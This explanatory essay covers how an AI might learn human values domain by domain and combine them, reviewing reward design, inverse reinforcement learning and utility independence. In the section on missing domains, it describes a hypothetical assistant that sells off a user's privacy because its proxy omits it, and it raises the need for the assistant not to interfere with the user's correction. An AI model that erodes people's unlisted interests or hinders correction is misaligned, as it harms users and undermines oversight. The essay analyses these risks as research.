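# Can an AI learn human values one domain at a time and combine them into general values?

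## What it means to learn values one domain at a time

Value learning is the branch of AI research that tries to build systems that learn what people value and act on it. People care about many things and find it hard to quantify even their own preferences, so researchers try to have the system learn from what people do, choose and say, rather than write its goals by hand. But Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, criticized the field for having no satisfactory definition of human values.

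Some approaches would have an AI system learn what people value one domain at a time. Someone would then combine the results into general values, meaning a single evaluation that covers every domain, the trade-offs between domains, and cases that never came up during learning. For example, the builders of a household assistant, an AI system that helps one person (the user) run their home, might want it to learn what the user wants for their health, their privacy and their money. The assistant might learn each of these well and still not know what to do when an insurer offers a cheaper policy in exchange for the readings from the user's fitness watch.

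### How a system represents and learns values

A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if someone's preferences are consistent enough, some utility function reproduces them. The numbers have no natural zero or unit, so doubling them all leaves the preferences they describe unchanged. Real people break the consistency conditions, as Sotala notes, and a utility function also leaves out the reasons behind a preference. A local utility is a utility function over the features of one domain only. For example, the assistant's local utility for money depends only on balances and bills.

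In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the highest total score. The reward function gives the score for each step. The assistant might earn a point for each bill it pays on time and lose ten for each dose of medicine it fails to mention.

A reward model is a network that developers train on human judgements to predict which of two responses people prefer. Developers usually fit the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

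$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

When two options have equal scores, the model predicts even odds, and when the scores differ by 1, it gives the higher-scored option about a 73% chance of being preferred. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the method needs no absolute scores because the model only has to rank pairs correctly. Adding 100 to every score changes none of the predictions, which is one reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility.

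Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), but found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a difficulty that later work still reports. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. A learner might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when she only wants to avoid the flu. Both explanations fit her trip to the clinic, and they predict different choices only if, say, she turns out to be immune. Ng and Russell still thought the reward function worth finding. They call it the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*), more so than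 a record of what the person did.

### Narrow and ambitious value learning

Ambitious value learning tries to learn all of a person's values. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah describes it as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour, good enough that a system maximising it could serve people better than they could serve themselves. Such a function has to give sensible results in situations that nobody has met. Shah thinks this is particularly hard because people have not yet developed criteria for judging such situations.

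Narrow value learning is more modest. Shah's *What is narrow value learning?* (2019) defines it by the system's behaviour, which should be what we want within a limited domain but need not be outside it. Imitating people counts, although an imitator cannot do better than the person it imitates. A system that learns from people's preferences between behaviours can do better, because a supervisor can often recognise good work that she could not do herself.

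Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, draws the line in a different place. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* the narrow learner picks up a person's subgoals and instrumental values, meaning things the person wants for the sake of something else. It learns that he is trying to schedule an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or to fix a bug without introducing new ones. The ambitious learner works out his preferences over very long-term outcomes and could go on pursuing them if he died tomorrow. It might also choose subgoals over the coming months and years that he would never have chosen, if it judged that they served his real aims better. (Christiano suspects that narrow learning goes further than it first appears.)

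Shah defines a narrow value learner by the domain in which it behaves well, while Christiano defines it by which of the person's aims it has learned, so a system can meet one definition and not the other. Suppose that the household assistant just repeats the user's past grocery orders. Shah would count it as a narrow value learner because it does what the user wants in the kitchen, but it hasn't learned any of the user's goals, as Christiano's definition requires. A commenter on Shah's post raised this mismatch. Shah replied that he saw the definitions as two ways of pointing at the same thing, because a good enough imitator would have to learn instrumental goals to work. That is plausible for a very good imitator but much less so for the grocery assistant. Shah's definition is more useful for learning values domain by domain because it ties each learner to a set of cases on which people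 can check it. Christiano's is a useful warning that what the learner picks up in a domain may be only a means, like Miriam's vaccination.

Shah ranks narrow methods by the range of inputs on which they give sensible results. A program that learns which food someone likes ranks near the bottom, well below one that learns their life goals and helps them reach those goals in both the short and the long term. A method that gave sensible results on all possible inputs would behave well everywhere, which is very nearly the goal of ambitious value learning. Shah acknowledges a difference, which is that ambitious value learning only defines the right behaviour, while the widest narrow method also includes a practical way of producing it.

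Learning one domain at a time assumes that a system can move up this ranking by combining several learners instead of broadening one. The combination may be narrower than it looks. A health learner, a privacy learner and a money learner could each behave perfectly on the cases their builders had in mind, yet none of them would have seen anything like the insurer's offer.

### Two meanings of "domain"

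Researchers use "domain" for both settings and kinds of value, and what it takes to combine the domains depends on which one they mean.

Take settings. A person brings the same values into the kitchen, the car and the office, and only the surroundings change. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build a model on this idea. Someone fetches coffee, drives to work and talks to colleagues; each task has its own goal, but the person carries a concern for health, financial well-being and moral and legal principles into all of them. The reward in any task is then

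$$Y = \theta_\star + R$$

where $R$ is the known reward for the task at hand and $\theta_\star$ is the part that belongs to the person and stays the same throughout. One task cannot reveal $\theta_\star$, because infinitely many candidates would produce the same behaviour in it. A series of chosen tasks can. The learner lets the person either stay in a state or leave for a reference state worth zero, and attaches a known bonus or penalty to staying. The person's choice shows whether $\theta_\star$ for that state lies above or below a known number. Each demonstration halves the remaining interval, so ten of them shrink an interval of width 2 to about 0.002.

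Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, do something similar for robots. A designer writes a separate reward function $\tilde\theta_i$ for each training environment $M_i$, and the method treats every one of them as evidence about a single common reward function $\theta$:

$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta_{1:N}, M_{1:N}) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta, M_i)$$

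The score for a candidate $\theta$ is its prior probability multiplied by how likely a designer who held $\theta$ would have been to write each of those reward functions for its environment. The candidates that explain all the evidence score highest. Nobody has to decide how much weight to give the kitchen relative to the hallway, because both give information about the same numbers. $\theta$ already includes any trade-offs, such as how far to stay from a vase and how far from a person's head.

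Kinds of value are another matter. What someone regards as private and what keeps them healthy are different quantities, and no shared $\theta$ settles how they compare unless somebody has put the comparison in. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore work in two stages. They learn one function for each value from experts' judgements, and then learn from a person's own choices the weights that combine those functions. Their running example is a driver with two routes:

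| Route | Efficiency (time) | Sustainability (fuel) | Total when efficiency has weight 2 and sustainability weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The city route is better on time and the highway is better on fuel, so the two functions alone don't determine the choice. With the driver's weights, the highway wins, even though it is slower and this driver ranks time above fuel. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues caution that the result depends on the units. If time is measured in units half as long, −1.8 becomes −3.6 and −2.1 becomes −4.2. With the weights still at 2 and 1, the totals are then −9.2 for the city and −9.6 for the highway, so the city route wins even though the driver's preferences have not changed.

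Reward models have the same problem, though less visibly. If a privacy model and a money model both show a reward difference of 1 between two options, people choose about equally consistently in the two cases, but they may still care more about one than the other. Training a single reward model on overall judgements does not help much, because the weights are still there but hidden. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a preference label records which response won, but not which dimensions decided it or how much each counted.

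A domain can be a setting or a value, and the two are easy to confuse. "Health" can mean a setting (appointments, prescriptions, the pharmacy) or the value of being well. If the assistant learns "health" by watching the user at the pharmacy, where they pick the cheaper generic drug and refuse to give a phone number, the function it learns will already include some concern for money and privacy. If separate functions for money and privacy are then added, the assistant will count both concerns twice.

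### Why anyone would divide the work

The most obvious reason is that smaller questions are easier. Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people who designed reward functions for a grid world and 60 who did so for a simulated robot arm moving around a table, a vase and a person. Everyone worked both on one environment at a time and on all the environments together. Working on one at a time took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret on new environments. Regret is the true reward that the robot loses by following the reward function it inferred. In the grid world, participants gave the one-at-a-time method an average ease rating of 5.49, against 2.35 for the joint method.

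The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With two features the joint task was already easy, and with all five the separate tasks were no simpler than the joint one. The time saving was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. Participants could also see the path the robot was supposed to take, so they never had to work out what they wanted. The task was divided by setting, and in each setting designers traded off all the features present from the start. The results are good evidence that people specify a reward more easily in pieces, but they don't show whether anyone can learn values such as privacy and money separately and combine them afterwards.

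Dividing values by kind is attractive because specialists can judge each kind separately. A doctor can say which of two diets is healthier without knowing anything about the user's savings. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people in a given society roughly agree on what each value means in practice and differ mainly in how they weight the values. If so, the builders could learn the three local utilities once, from specialists, and reuse them in every home. For each new user, the assistant would then need only the weights, which amount to two numbers because only their ratios matter. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption will not always hold. Fairness, for instance, can mean balanced give and take or an equal split of the work.

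Asking about each domain separately also makes each answer more informative. When an annotator says which of two plans is better overall, the learner has to compare many similar cases to guess whether cost or privacy decided the choice. Asking which plan is more private removes most of that guesswork. Builders can also start on one domain before they have data on the others.

### What the approach assumes

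In the simplest way of putting the pieces together, the household assistant scores an outcome $x$ by a weighted sum of its three local utilities:

$$U(x) = w_h\,u_h(x) + w_p\,u_p(x) + w_m\,u_m(x)$$

Suppose the insurer's offer comes with a walking programme, and accepting it would change the local utilities by +0.5 for health, −3 for privacy and +4 for money. With every weight at 1, the total is +1.5 and the assistant accepts. Doubling the weight on privacy makes the total −1.5, so the assistant declines, even though everything it learned within the three domains is the same.

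To get from there to general values, the builders have to assume three things:

1. The assistant can find weights that say how much a difference in one domain counts, for this user, against a difference in another.
2. What the assistant learns about the user's values in one domain tells it something about their values in another.
3. The value of something in one domain does not depend on the state of another, or else the assistant can model how it does.

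The insurer's offer illustrates the need for weights. When the assistant knows a lot about how the user treats money but almost nothing about how they treat privacy, it has to use evidence from the first to make predictions about the second. If the user reads every contract and distrusts free trials, perhaps they would also distrust a free doorbell camera. This is one case of what de Font-Reaulx calls the value generalization problem, which is how to predict what people value in situations where they haven't had a chance to show it.

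Domains can depend on each other. The user may be happy to share heart-rate readings while they are well but mind very much after a diagnosis, when the insurer could use the readings to raise their premium. The weighted sum can't represent this change, because it gives the same loss of privacy the same score before and after the diagnosis.

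## Dividing values into domains and learning from each

Before the builders of the household assistant collect any data, they have to decide whether to divide values into domains by setting, by kind of value, or by the psychological process behind a value. The choice determines which trade-offs show up in the data and which ones someone has to add afterwards.

### Where to draw the boundaries

Settings are the easiest domains to tell apart. Anyone can see when the user has left the pharmacy and walked into the supermarket, and the builders can watch what the user does in each. All of a person's values operate at once in any setting, so their behaviour there already contains trade-offs. If the user pays two euros more to avoid a loyalty card, that is evidence about privacy and money together. But the builders can't see which values were involved. The user may care about privacy, or may just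 not want another card in their wallet. Settings are also a poor guide to values that ordinary life rarely tests. From a year of shopping trips, the builders would learn very little about the treatment someone would want if they became seriously ill.

Psychologists have already made lists of the kinds of value. Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values has ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and others developed, groups moral concerns under care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A list makes gaps easier to spot, because builders can check whether the assistant has learned anything about each entry.

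Neither list fits the assistant's job very well, though. Schwartz puts wealth under power and health mostly under security, and privacy isn't one of his ten values. Moral foundations theory covers moral judgements, which leaves out most of what the assistant does, such as setting the thermostat. Schwartz arranges his values in a circle, where neighbours tend to go together and opposites to conflict. Someone who cares a lot about power usually cares less about universalism, and ten separate learners would lose that information. Dividing values by kind also removes trade-offs from the evidence. A questionnaire can show that security matters a great deal to the user, but not how many heart-rate readings they would share for a ten-euro discount.

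The case for dividing values by psychological process is that a utility function represents them all as numbers, although people treat some very differently from others. The user would switch coffee brands to save fifty cents but might not break a religious fast for any sum. Someone's religion also helps to predict what they eat, while their taste in wallpaper probably doesn't. People are fairly honest about which train seat they like and less so about how much they give to charity, so the assistant should sometimes trust what the user does over what they say. Some values also settle early in life while others keep changing. If the assistant knew a value's type, it would know which evidence to trust, how far to generalise, and when to stop offering trades.

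One objection is that a utility function can already represent the fast by giving a broken fast an enormous penalty. Labelling the fast as religious adds nothing unless the label changes what the assistant learns or does. Supporters of the division accept this, and think the label changes both. A harder objection is that sorting values into types does not solve the main problem, because the assistant still has to weigh a value of one type against a value of another. People's values are also mixed up with their beliefs about the world, and programmers are unlikely to write a good representation of each type by hand. A powerful enough learner might find the types by itself in records of human behaviour. The builders would then need a way to check that it had found the right ones, but they would need that for hand-written types too.

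I would not expect the psychological types to make good learning domains, but they make a useful list of things to test. An assistant that handles the user's food preferences well could still fail badly on their religious ones, and nobody would find out without trying both. Settings are better for the learning itself, because the evidence comes with trade-offs in it. Builders who divide by kind also face a problem of counting, since splitting health into diet, sleep and exercise can triple its influence on a simple sum. (They could instead group domains by how training on one changes a model's conduct in another, but they can only discover those groups by training and testing.)

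### Independent reward design, step by step

The clearest worked-out method for learning values one setting at a time is Ratner and colleagues' independent reward design. A designer writes a separate reward function for each environment, and the robot infers what the functions have in common.

The designer starts with a single environment $M_i$ and adjusts a reward function $\tilde\theta_i$ until the robot behaves well there. Each $\tilde\theta_i$ is a list of numbers, usually one weight for each feature of the environment. The weights can be wrong as long as they produce the right behaviour in that environment, so the method uses the behaviour as its evidence instead of taking the weights literally.

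The next step is to ask how likely the designer would have been to write $\tilde\theta_i$ if their true reward function were some candidate $\theta$. Ratner and colleagues answer with an observation model:

$$P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta, M_i) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, R(\xi^*_{\tilde\theta_i};\, \theta)\big)}{Z_i(\theta)}$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and $\xi^*_{\tilde\theta_i}$ is the best trajectory in $M_i$ according to the reward function the designer wrote. $R(\xi^*_{\tilde\theta_i}; \theta)$ is the score of that trajectory under the candidate $\theta$. $\beta$ measures how reliable the designer is. At $\beta = 0$ they write reward functions at random, and when $\beta$ is large they almost always write one that leads to the best behaviour. $Z_i(\theta)$ adds up the same exponential over every reward function the designer could have written, which makes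 the probabilities sum to 1.

Bayes' rule then multiplies the candidate's prior probability by this expression for every environment. Scaling the results for all the candidates to add up to 1 gives each candidate's posterior, the probability that $\theta$ is the true reward function given everything the designer wrote.

For example, suppose the household assistant learns from two settings. At the supermarket it can accept a loyalty card and gain one unit of money, or refuse and keep one unit of privacy. At the pharmacy it can share the user's medical history and gain one unit of health, or stay silent and keep one unit of privacy. The builder writes a reward function for the supermarket that makes the assistant refuse the card, and one for the pharmacy that makes it share the history. Take three candidates for the true weights, equally likely at the start, with $\beta = 1$ and as many possible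 reward functions leading to one behaviour as to the other:

| Candidate | Health | Privacy | Money | Probability of "refuse the card" | Probability of "share the history" | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 62% |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 10% |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 28% |

After the supermarket alone, A and B are tied at 42% each. Adding the pharmacy breaks the tie and raises the probability that health outweighs money from 67% to 90%. Neither setting compares health with money directly, but both include privacy, so the two can be compared through it. With a more reliable builder ($\beta = 3$), candidate A would reach 95%.

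Real problems have too many candidates for a table like this. Computing $Z_i$ exactly would mean planning a trajectory for every reward function the designer might have written, so Ratner and colleagues estimate it from a random sample. They then use the Metropolis algorithm, which moves from candidate to candidate and spends more time on the probable ones.

In a new environment, the robot maximises its expected reward over the whole posterior. When rewards are linear in the features, this is the same as planning with the average weights, which here are about 2.8 for health, 1.8 for privacy and 1.4 for money. Averaging discards the uncertainty, so the assistant would keep sharing the user's medical history in similar cases, despite a 10% chance that candidate B is right and the user minds very much. Ratner and colleagues mention risk-averse planning as an alternative.

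The multiplication in Bayes' rule assumes that the designer writes each reward function without looking at the others. This assumption is easy to violate. If a tired designer copies the weights from the first environment into the second, the formula counts the same evidence twice.

### What the user studies found

In both user studies, participants did better with this method than with the usual practice of writing one reward function for all the environments at once. They used sliders to set weights for types of terrain in the grid worlds and for the robot arm's distance from a person's head and torso, a vase and the table. The method saved time, reduced regret and raised the ease-of-use rating by an average of 84.6%.

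The divided method also uses Bayesian inference, which alone might explain its advantage. Ratner and colleagues therefore applied the same inference to the jointly written reward function, treating it as evidence about a true reward. This improved the joint method, but the divided method still led to significantly less regret in both studies, so splitting the work seems to help by itself. In the grid worlds, everyone also did the divided task first, so any benefit of practice went to the joint method.

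Three further experiments, each with 80 people, tested when dividing helps. One varied how many reward functions produce the desired path in an environment. When many do, the designer finishes quickly, but the result is weak evidence because many wrong reward functions also produce that path. Dividing reduced regret significantly in these easy environments. In environments where only a few reward functions work, the improvement was smaller and not significant. Dividing helps most when the environments are easy to satisfy separately but hard to satisfy all at once.

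In another experiment, dividing helped when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features, but not when it contained two or all five. The ease ratings give the strongest evidence for this pattern. The differences in time and regret at three and four features were not statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons, although less strict tests supported them.

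Across the follow-up experiments, dividing saved 25.7% of the time and reduced regret by 43.6%, which are smaller gains than in the main studies. For the first main study, Ratner and colleagues had chosen grid worlds that each lacked some of the features, which favours dividing. The smaller figures are probably the safer guide to what a builder should expect from a less favourable set of environments.

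The studies also made the task easier than it would be for the builders of the household assistant. The experimenters showed participants the path to produce, gave them the full list of relevant features at the start, and used the same true reward function in every environment. A real user might tell a doctor everything and an insurer nothing. If the assistant's features record only how much information it shares, and not who receives it, no single $\theta$ fits both settings, and applying Bayes' rule will produce a compromise that suits neither.

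### Later methods choose the settings

Ratner and colleagues left open how to choose a good subset from a large collection of environments. Recent work has taken up that question.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, show that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward function ambiguous. Their analysis is geometric. If people give perfectly reliable feedback, every demonstration, comparison or correction comes down to one or more inequalities of the form

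$$w^\top\big(\Phi(\xi^+) - \Phi(\xi^-)\big) \ge 0$$

where $w$ is the list of weights and $\Phi$ gives the total of each feature along the preferred trajectory $\xi^+$ and the rejected one $\xi^-$. Each inequality cuts away part of the space of possible weights. In the earlier example, refusing the loyalty card shows that privacy counts at least as much as money, which leaves half of the space. Sharing the medical history shows that health counts at least as much as privacy, and the two together leave one sixth. A thousand more trips to the supermarket could pin down the ratio of privacy to money very precisely, but they would never reveal anything about health.

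Larian and colleagues first pick the environments that together rule out the most candidates, then choose the informative feedback in each that takes the fewest resources to collect. With the same total resources, this led to substantially lower regret in new environments than spreading the feedback evenly. The best kind of feedback depended on the number of queries. With only five, demonstrations narrowed the possibilities most, because one demonstration implies that the chosen action was at least as good as every alternative. With unlimited queries, comparisons did better.

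A robot can also invent the settings it needs. CRED, the method in Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, keeps a probability distribution over the weights and samples several very different possibilities from it. It plans the best trajectory for each, shows the person two of them and asks which they prefer. It chooses the pair, and the environment in which they take place, to maximise the expected drop in uncertainty:

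$$H(w) - \mathbb{E}_I\big[H(w \mid I)\big]$$

$H(w)$ measures how uncertain the robot is about the weights now, and the second term is how uncertain it expects to be after it hears the answer $I$. A delivery robot might replace grass with gravel on an imagined map because the person's answer would then reveal more about the weights. In simulations and a user study, Tung and colleagues recovered reward functions more accurately and with fewer questions than earlier methods. An assistant that worked this way could ask the user about a hypothetical offer from an insurer before a real one arrived.

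In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), language models write the reward function as program code, based on expert demonstrations, and an evolutionary search improves it. People can read the resulting code, which would help with the double-counting problem because builders could see in the code for the pharmacy that it already contains a term for money.

Larian et al. and Tung et al. both assume that one set of linear weights holds in every environment. Choosing better environments helps to estimate those weights, but it can't reveal a feature that is missing from the model.

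### The cost of a missing domain

Suppose the builders forget privacy, which effectively gives it a weight of zero in the weighted sum. The insurer's offer is worth +0.5 for health, −3 for privacy and +4 for money. With the other weights at 1, it scores +4.5, so the assistant accepts it and every similar offer that follows.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when this kind of omission does serious damage. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and a state $s$ specifies the level of each. The person's utility $U(s)$ increases with every attribute. But resources are limited and raising any attribute uses some of them, so only states that satisfy a constraint $C(s) \le 0$ are possible. Each attribute $i$ has a lowest possible level $b_i$. The person gives a robot a proxy utility function that covers only $J$ of the attributes,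 with $J < L$. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

Their first theorem says that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Suppose the world has settled and the user still has some privacy left. The assistant could raise its score by selling a little more of that privacy, so the world can't have settled yet. The assistant uses up the user's privacy because others value it and the score doesn't count it.

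The second theorem gives two conditions under which driving an omitted attribute to its minimum is disastrous. The first is that, for any level of utility $u$, the set of possible states with utility of at least $u$ is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall low enough to do real harm. When both hold, fully optimising the proxy takes the person's utility below any given level $u$, provided that the attribute's minimum is low enough for that $u$. This is true whichever attributes the person chose for the proxy and however the robot optimises it, even if the proxy leaves out only one attribute in a hundred.

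Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the first condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

which is how much utility the person gains per unit of resource spent on attribute $i$. The first condition holds if three things are true:

- Each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute increases, and tends to zero.
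- Both utility and resource use are sums of separate terms, one for each attribute.
- Raising any attribute always costs at least some fixed minimum.

The first sale of data might pay for a dentist, while the hundredth adds to savings that the user hardly notices. If the user could always trade one unit of privacy for two units of money, and always preferred the money, selling all the data would be right.

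Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because these are easier to measure. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a utility of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four are at 5. After that, the proxy keeps improving but utility falls. At the end, revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each, the other two are at zero, and utility is about 14.1, lower than at the start. Someone who checked only the early results would have concluded that the proxy worked.

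The model leaves doubt about how often this happens, because it assumes that all the attributes compete for the same resources. If the assistant could protect the user's privacy without sacrificing health or money, it would have no reason to reduce privacy. The theorem also describes unlimited optimisation of a fixed proxy, and it does not establish how soon the losses begin. In the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly research digest, Rohin Shah called the paper a nice formalisation of several important points. Elsewhere in the same issue, he wrote that he does not much like the general picture of AI risk as a utility maximiser with the wrong reward function, though he thought his was probably a minority view.

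Later theory suggests that a complete list of domains would not be enough either. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a fixed objective has to carry before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. They consider objectives that score outcomes only, and derive a lower bound:

$$\mathbb{I}(r^*; \hat r) \ge \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

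The left side is the information that the agent's reward function $\hat r$ contains about the true one, $r^*$. On the right, $p$ is the best chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. A result counts as a catastrophe if its true reward is below $V^\dagger$. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when an agent maximises the best objective that carries no information about what people want. The divergence $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how different two probability distributions are, here those of two weighted coins that land heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$.

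The designer has to supply roughly the amount of information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes needed in case some turn out to be unattainable. For a coding agent that runs a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome could take terabytes, and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes.

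How much this matters for domain-by-domain learning depends on whether values generalise. The main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A second version assumes perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues leave fuller kinds of generalisation to future work. If evidence about a user's values carries over well from one case to the next, builders might need far less information than the bound suggests.

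Both papers recommend restraining the agent or updating its objective. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a robot that keeps every omitted attribute unchanged can only help, because any gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility. They admit that such a robot is hard to build, since it has to avoid changing many things that nobody has listed for it. Marklund and colleagues would limit the agent's capabilities, for example by stopping its training early or by keeping its behaviour close to that of an earlier model. They prove that an agent under the right amount of restraint can do better than an uninformed one, even with a very crude objective. However, it also achieves less than an unrestrained agent with good goals could.

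The other remedy is for the person to replace the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this fails too, because a robot could destroy a great deal of privacy for a tiny gain in money before the person had time to react. The only safe choice then is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, one that reduces an omitted attribute only as far as it needs to for the gain in the proxy. The person can then give the robot the $J$ attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity, and small improvements in the proxy are sure to increase utility. In the recommender example, revenue and engagement start with a sensitivity of 0.5 each and the other two with about 0.07, so the original proxy is the right one at first. When all four attributes reach 5, every sensitivity is 0.1, and the designers should stop the system.

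If the robot also holds the omitted attributes constant, the person can get an even better result by naming the most and least sensitive attributes each time. The robot then moves resources from the least sensitive attribute to the most sensitive one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeating this leads to the best possible state.

These updates require the person to know how much they currently care about every attribute, including those the robot has no information about. That is easier than listing every attribute in advance, because people often notice a loss they would never have thought to mention. But the user has to notice the loss in time, and the assistant must not interfere with the correction. If the user sees only a healthy bank balance and never learns which companies have bought their data, they have no reason to change the proxy.

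## Checking whether value in one domain depends on another

The household assistant could list every domain and learn an accurate local utility for each, yet still get the wrong total by adding them up. A plain sum treats a loss of privacy as equally bad whether the user is well or ill. Decision theorists have worked out which conditions a person's preferences must meet for such a sum to be correct, and how to test those conditions by offering the person gambles.

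### Three kinds of independence

The least demanding condition is preferential independence. A domain has it if the user would rank the outcomes in that domain in the same order whatever happened in the others. Boutilier (2014), in *2534 Lecture 3*, gives the example of a buyer who prefers red cars to blue ones however many doors they have. Dubus, Gonzales and Perny, in *Fast Recommendations using GAI Models*, describe a traveller who prefers first class when fares are discounted and second class when they are not, so she has no single ranking of the two classes. The assistant would likewise find no single ranking of spoken and silent medicine reminders if the user preferred spoken ones when alone and silent ones when guests were in the house.

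Utility independence also requires the user's choices between lotteries over the domain to stay the same whatever happens elsewhere. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose the user always ranks full recovery above lasting mild symptoms, and mild symptoms above serious illness. With savings in the bank, they would accept a treatment with an 80% chance of full recovery and a 20% chance of serious illness rather than live with the mild symptoms. Without savings they would refuse it, because they couldn't afford to be seriously ill. The ranking is the same in both cases. But on a scale from 0 for serious illness to 1 for full recovery, mild symptoms are worth less than 0.8 to the user with savings and more than 0.8 to the user without, so no single local utility for health fits both cases.

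When a domain $X$ is utility independent of everything else, $Y$, its local utility does exist. Bacchus and Grove (1995), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, give the form that the person's utility then takes:

$$u(X, Y) = f(Y) + g(Y)\,h(X), \qquad g(Y) > 0$$

The builders can learn the local utility $h$ once and use it everywhere. But $g$, which sets how much the domain counts, can still change with the state of the other domains.

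Additive independence removes this last dependence. It holds when the user cares only about the chances of each outcome within each domain, not about which outcomes occur together. Utility is a sum of local utilities if and only if this condition holds.

| Condition | What stays the same whatever happens in other domains | What the builders can learn separately |
|---|---|---|
| Preferential independence | The ranking of outcomes in the domain | A ranking |
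| Utility independence | Choices between lotteries over the domain | A local utility |
| Additive independence | The size of every gain and loss in the domain | A term in a plain sum |

### The lottery test

Suppose that the user's utility for health and privacy is as follows:

| | Privacy kept | Privacy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Good health | 100 | 60 |
| Bad health | 50 | 0 |

The builders offer the user two lotteries. The first has an even chance of good health with privacy kept and of bad health with privacy lost. The second has an even chance of good health with privacy lost and of bad health with privacy kept. Both give a 50% chance of good health and a 50% chance of keeping privacy, so a user whose utility was a plain sum would not care which one they got. This user does care:

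$$\tfrac12(100) + \tfrac12(0) = 50 \qquad\qquad \tfrac12(60) + \tfrac12(50) = 55$$

They prefer the second lottery, so a sum is wrong.

Asking for rankings would not have revealed this. The user prefers good health to bad in both columns, and keeping privacy to losing it in both rows. If the 100 were 110, the four outcomes would be in the same order, but a plain sum would fit them perfectly. The two domains are even utility independent, because each has only two outcomes and the user always prefers the lottery with the better chance of the good one.

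Boutilier sketches a proof that passing the test for every pair of lotteries like this guarantees a sum. Pick any reference outcome $(x_1^*, x_2^*)$. If the user is indifferent between an even chance of $(x_1, x_2)$ and $(x_1^*, x_2^*)$ and an even chance of $(x_1, x_2^*)$ and $(x_1^*, x_2)$, then

$$u(x_1, x_2) = u(x_1, x_2^*) + u(x_1^*, x_2) - u(x_1^*, x_2^*)$$

Every outcome's utility then follows from the utilities of outcomes that differ from the reference in only one domain. With bad health and lost privacy as the reference, the right-hand side is 60 + 50 − 0 = 110, but the true value is 100.

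The extra 10 points can lead to a bad decision. Suppose one learner correctly finds that good health is worth 60 points to a user who has already lost their privacy in a data leak. Another correctly finds that privacy is worth 50 points to the same user while they are ill. A plan that would restore both takes time and money worth 105 points to the user. The assistant adds 60 and 50, expects a gain of 5 and goes ahead, but restoring both is worth only 100, so the user ends up 5 points worse off.

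Learning each domain's value with the other domain at its best causes the opposite error. For a user who has both good health and privacy, losing good health lowers utility from 100 to 50, and losing privacy lowers it from 100 to 60. The assistant would value health at 50 and privacy at 40, for a total of only 90. It would then reject a plan that restores both if the plan's drawbacks were worth 95 points, although restoring both is worth 100. Averaging over both situations gives 55 for health and 45 for privacy, which add up to the correct 100. But the assistant would then recommend a treatment with drawbacks worth 52 points to a user whose privacy is intact, although recovery is worth only 50 to that user.

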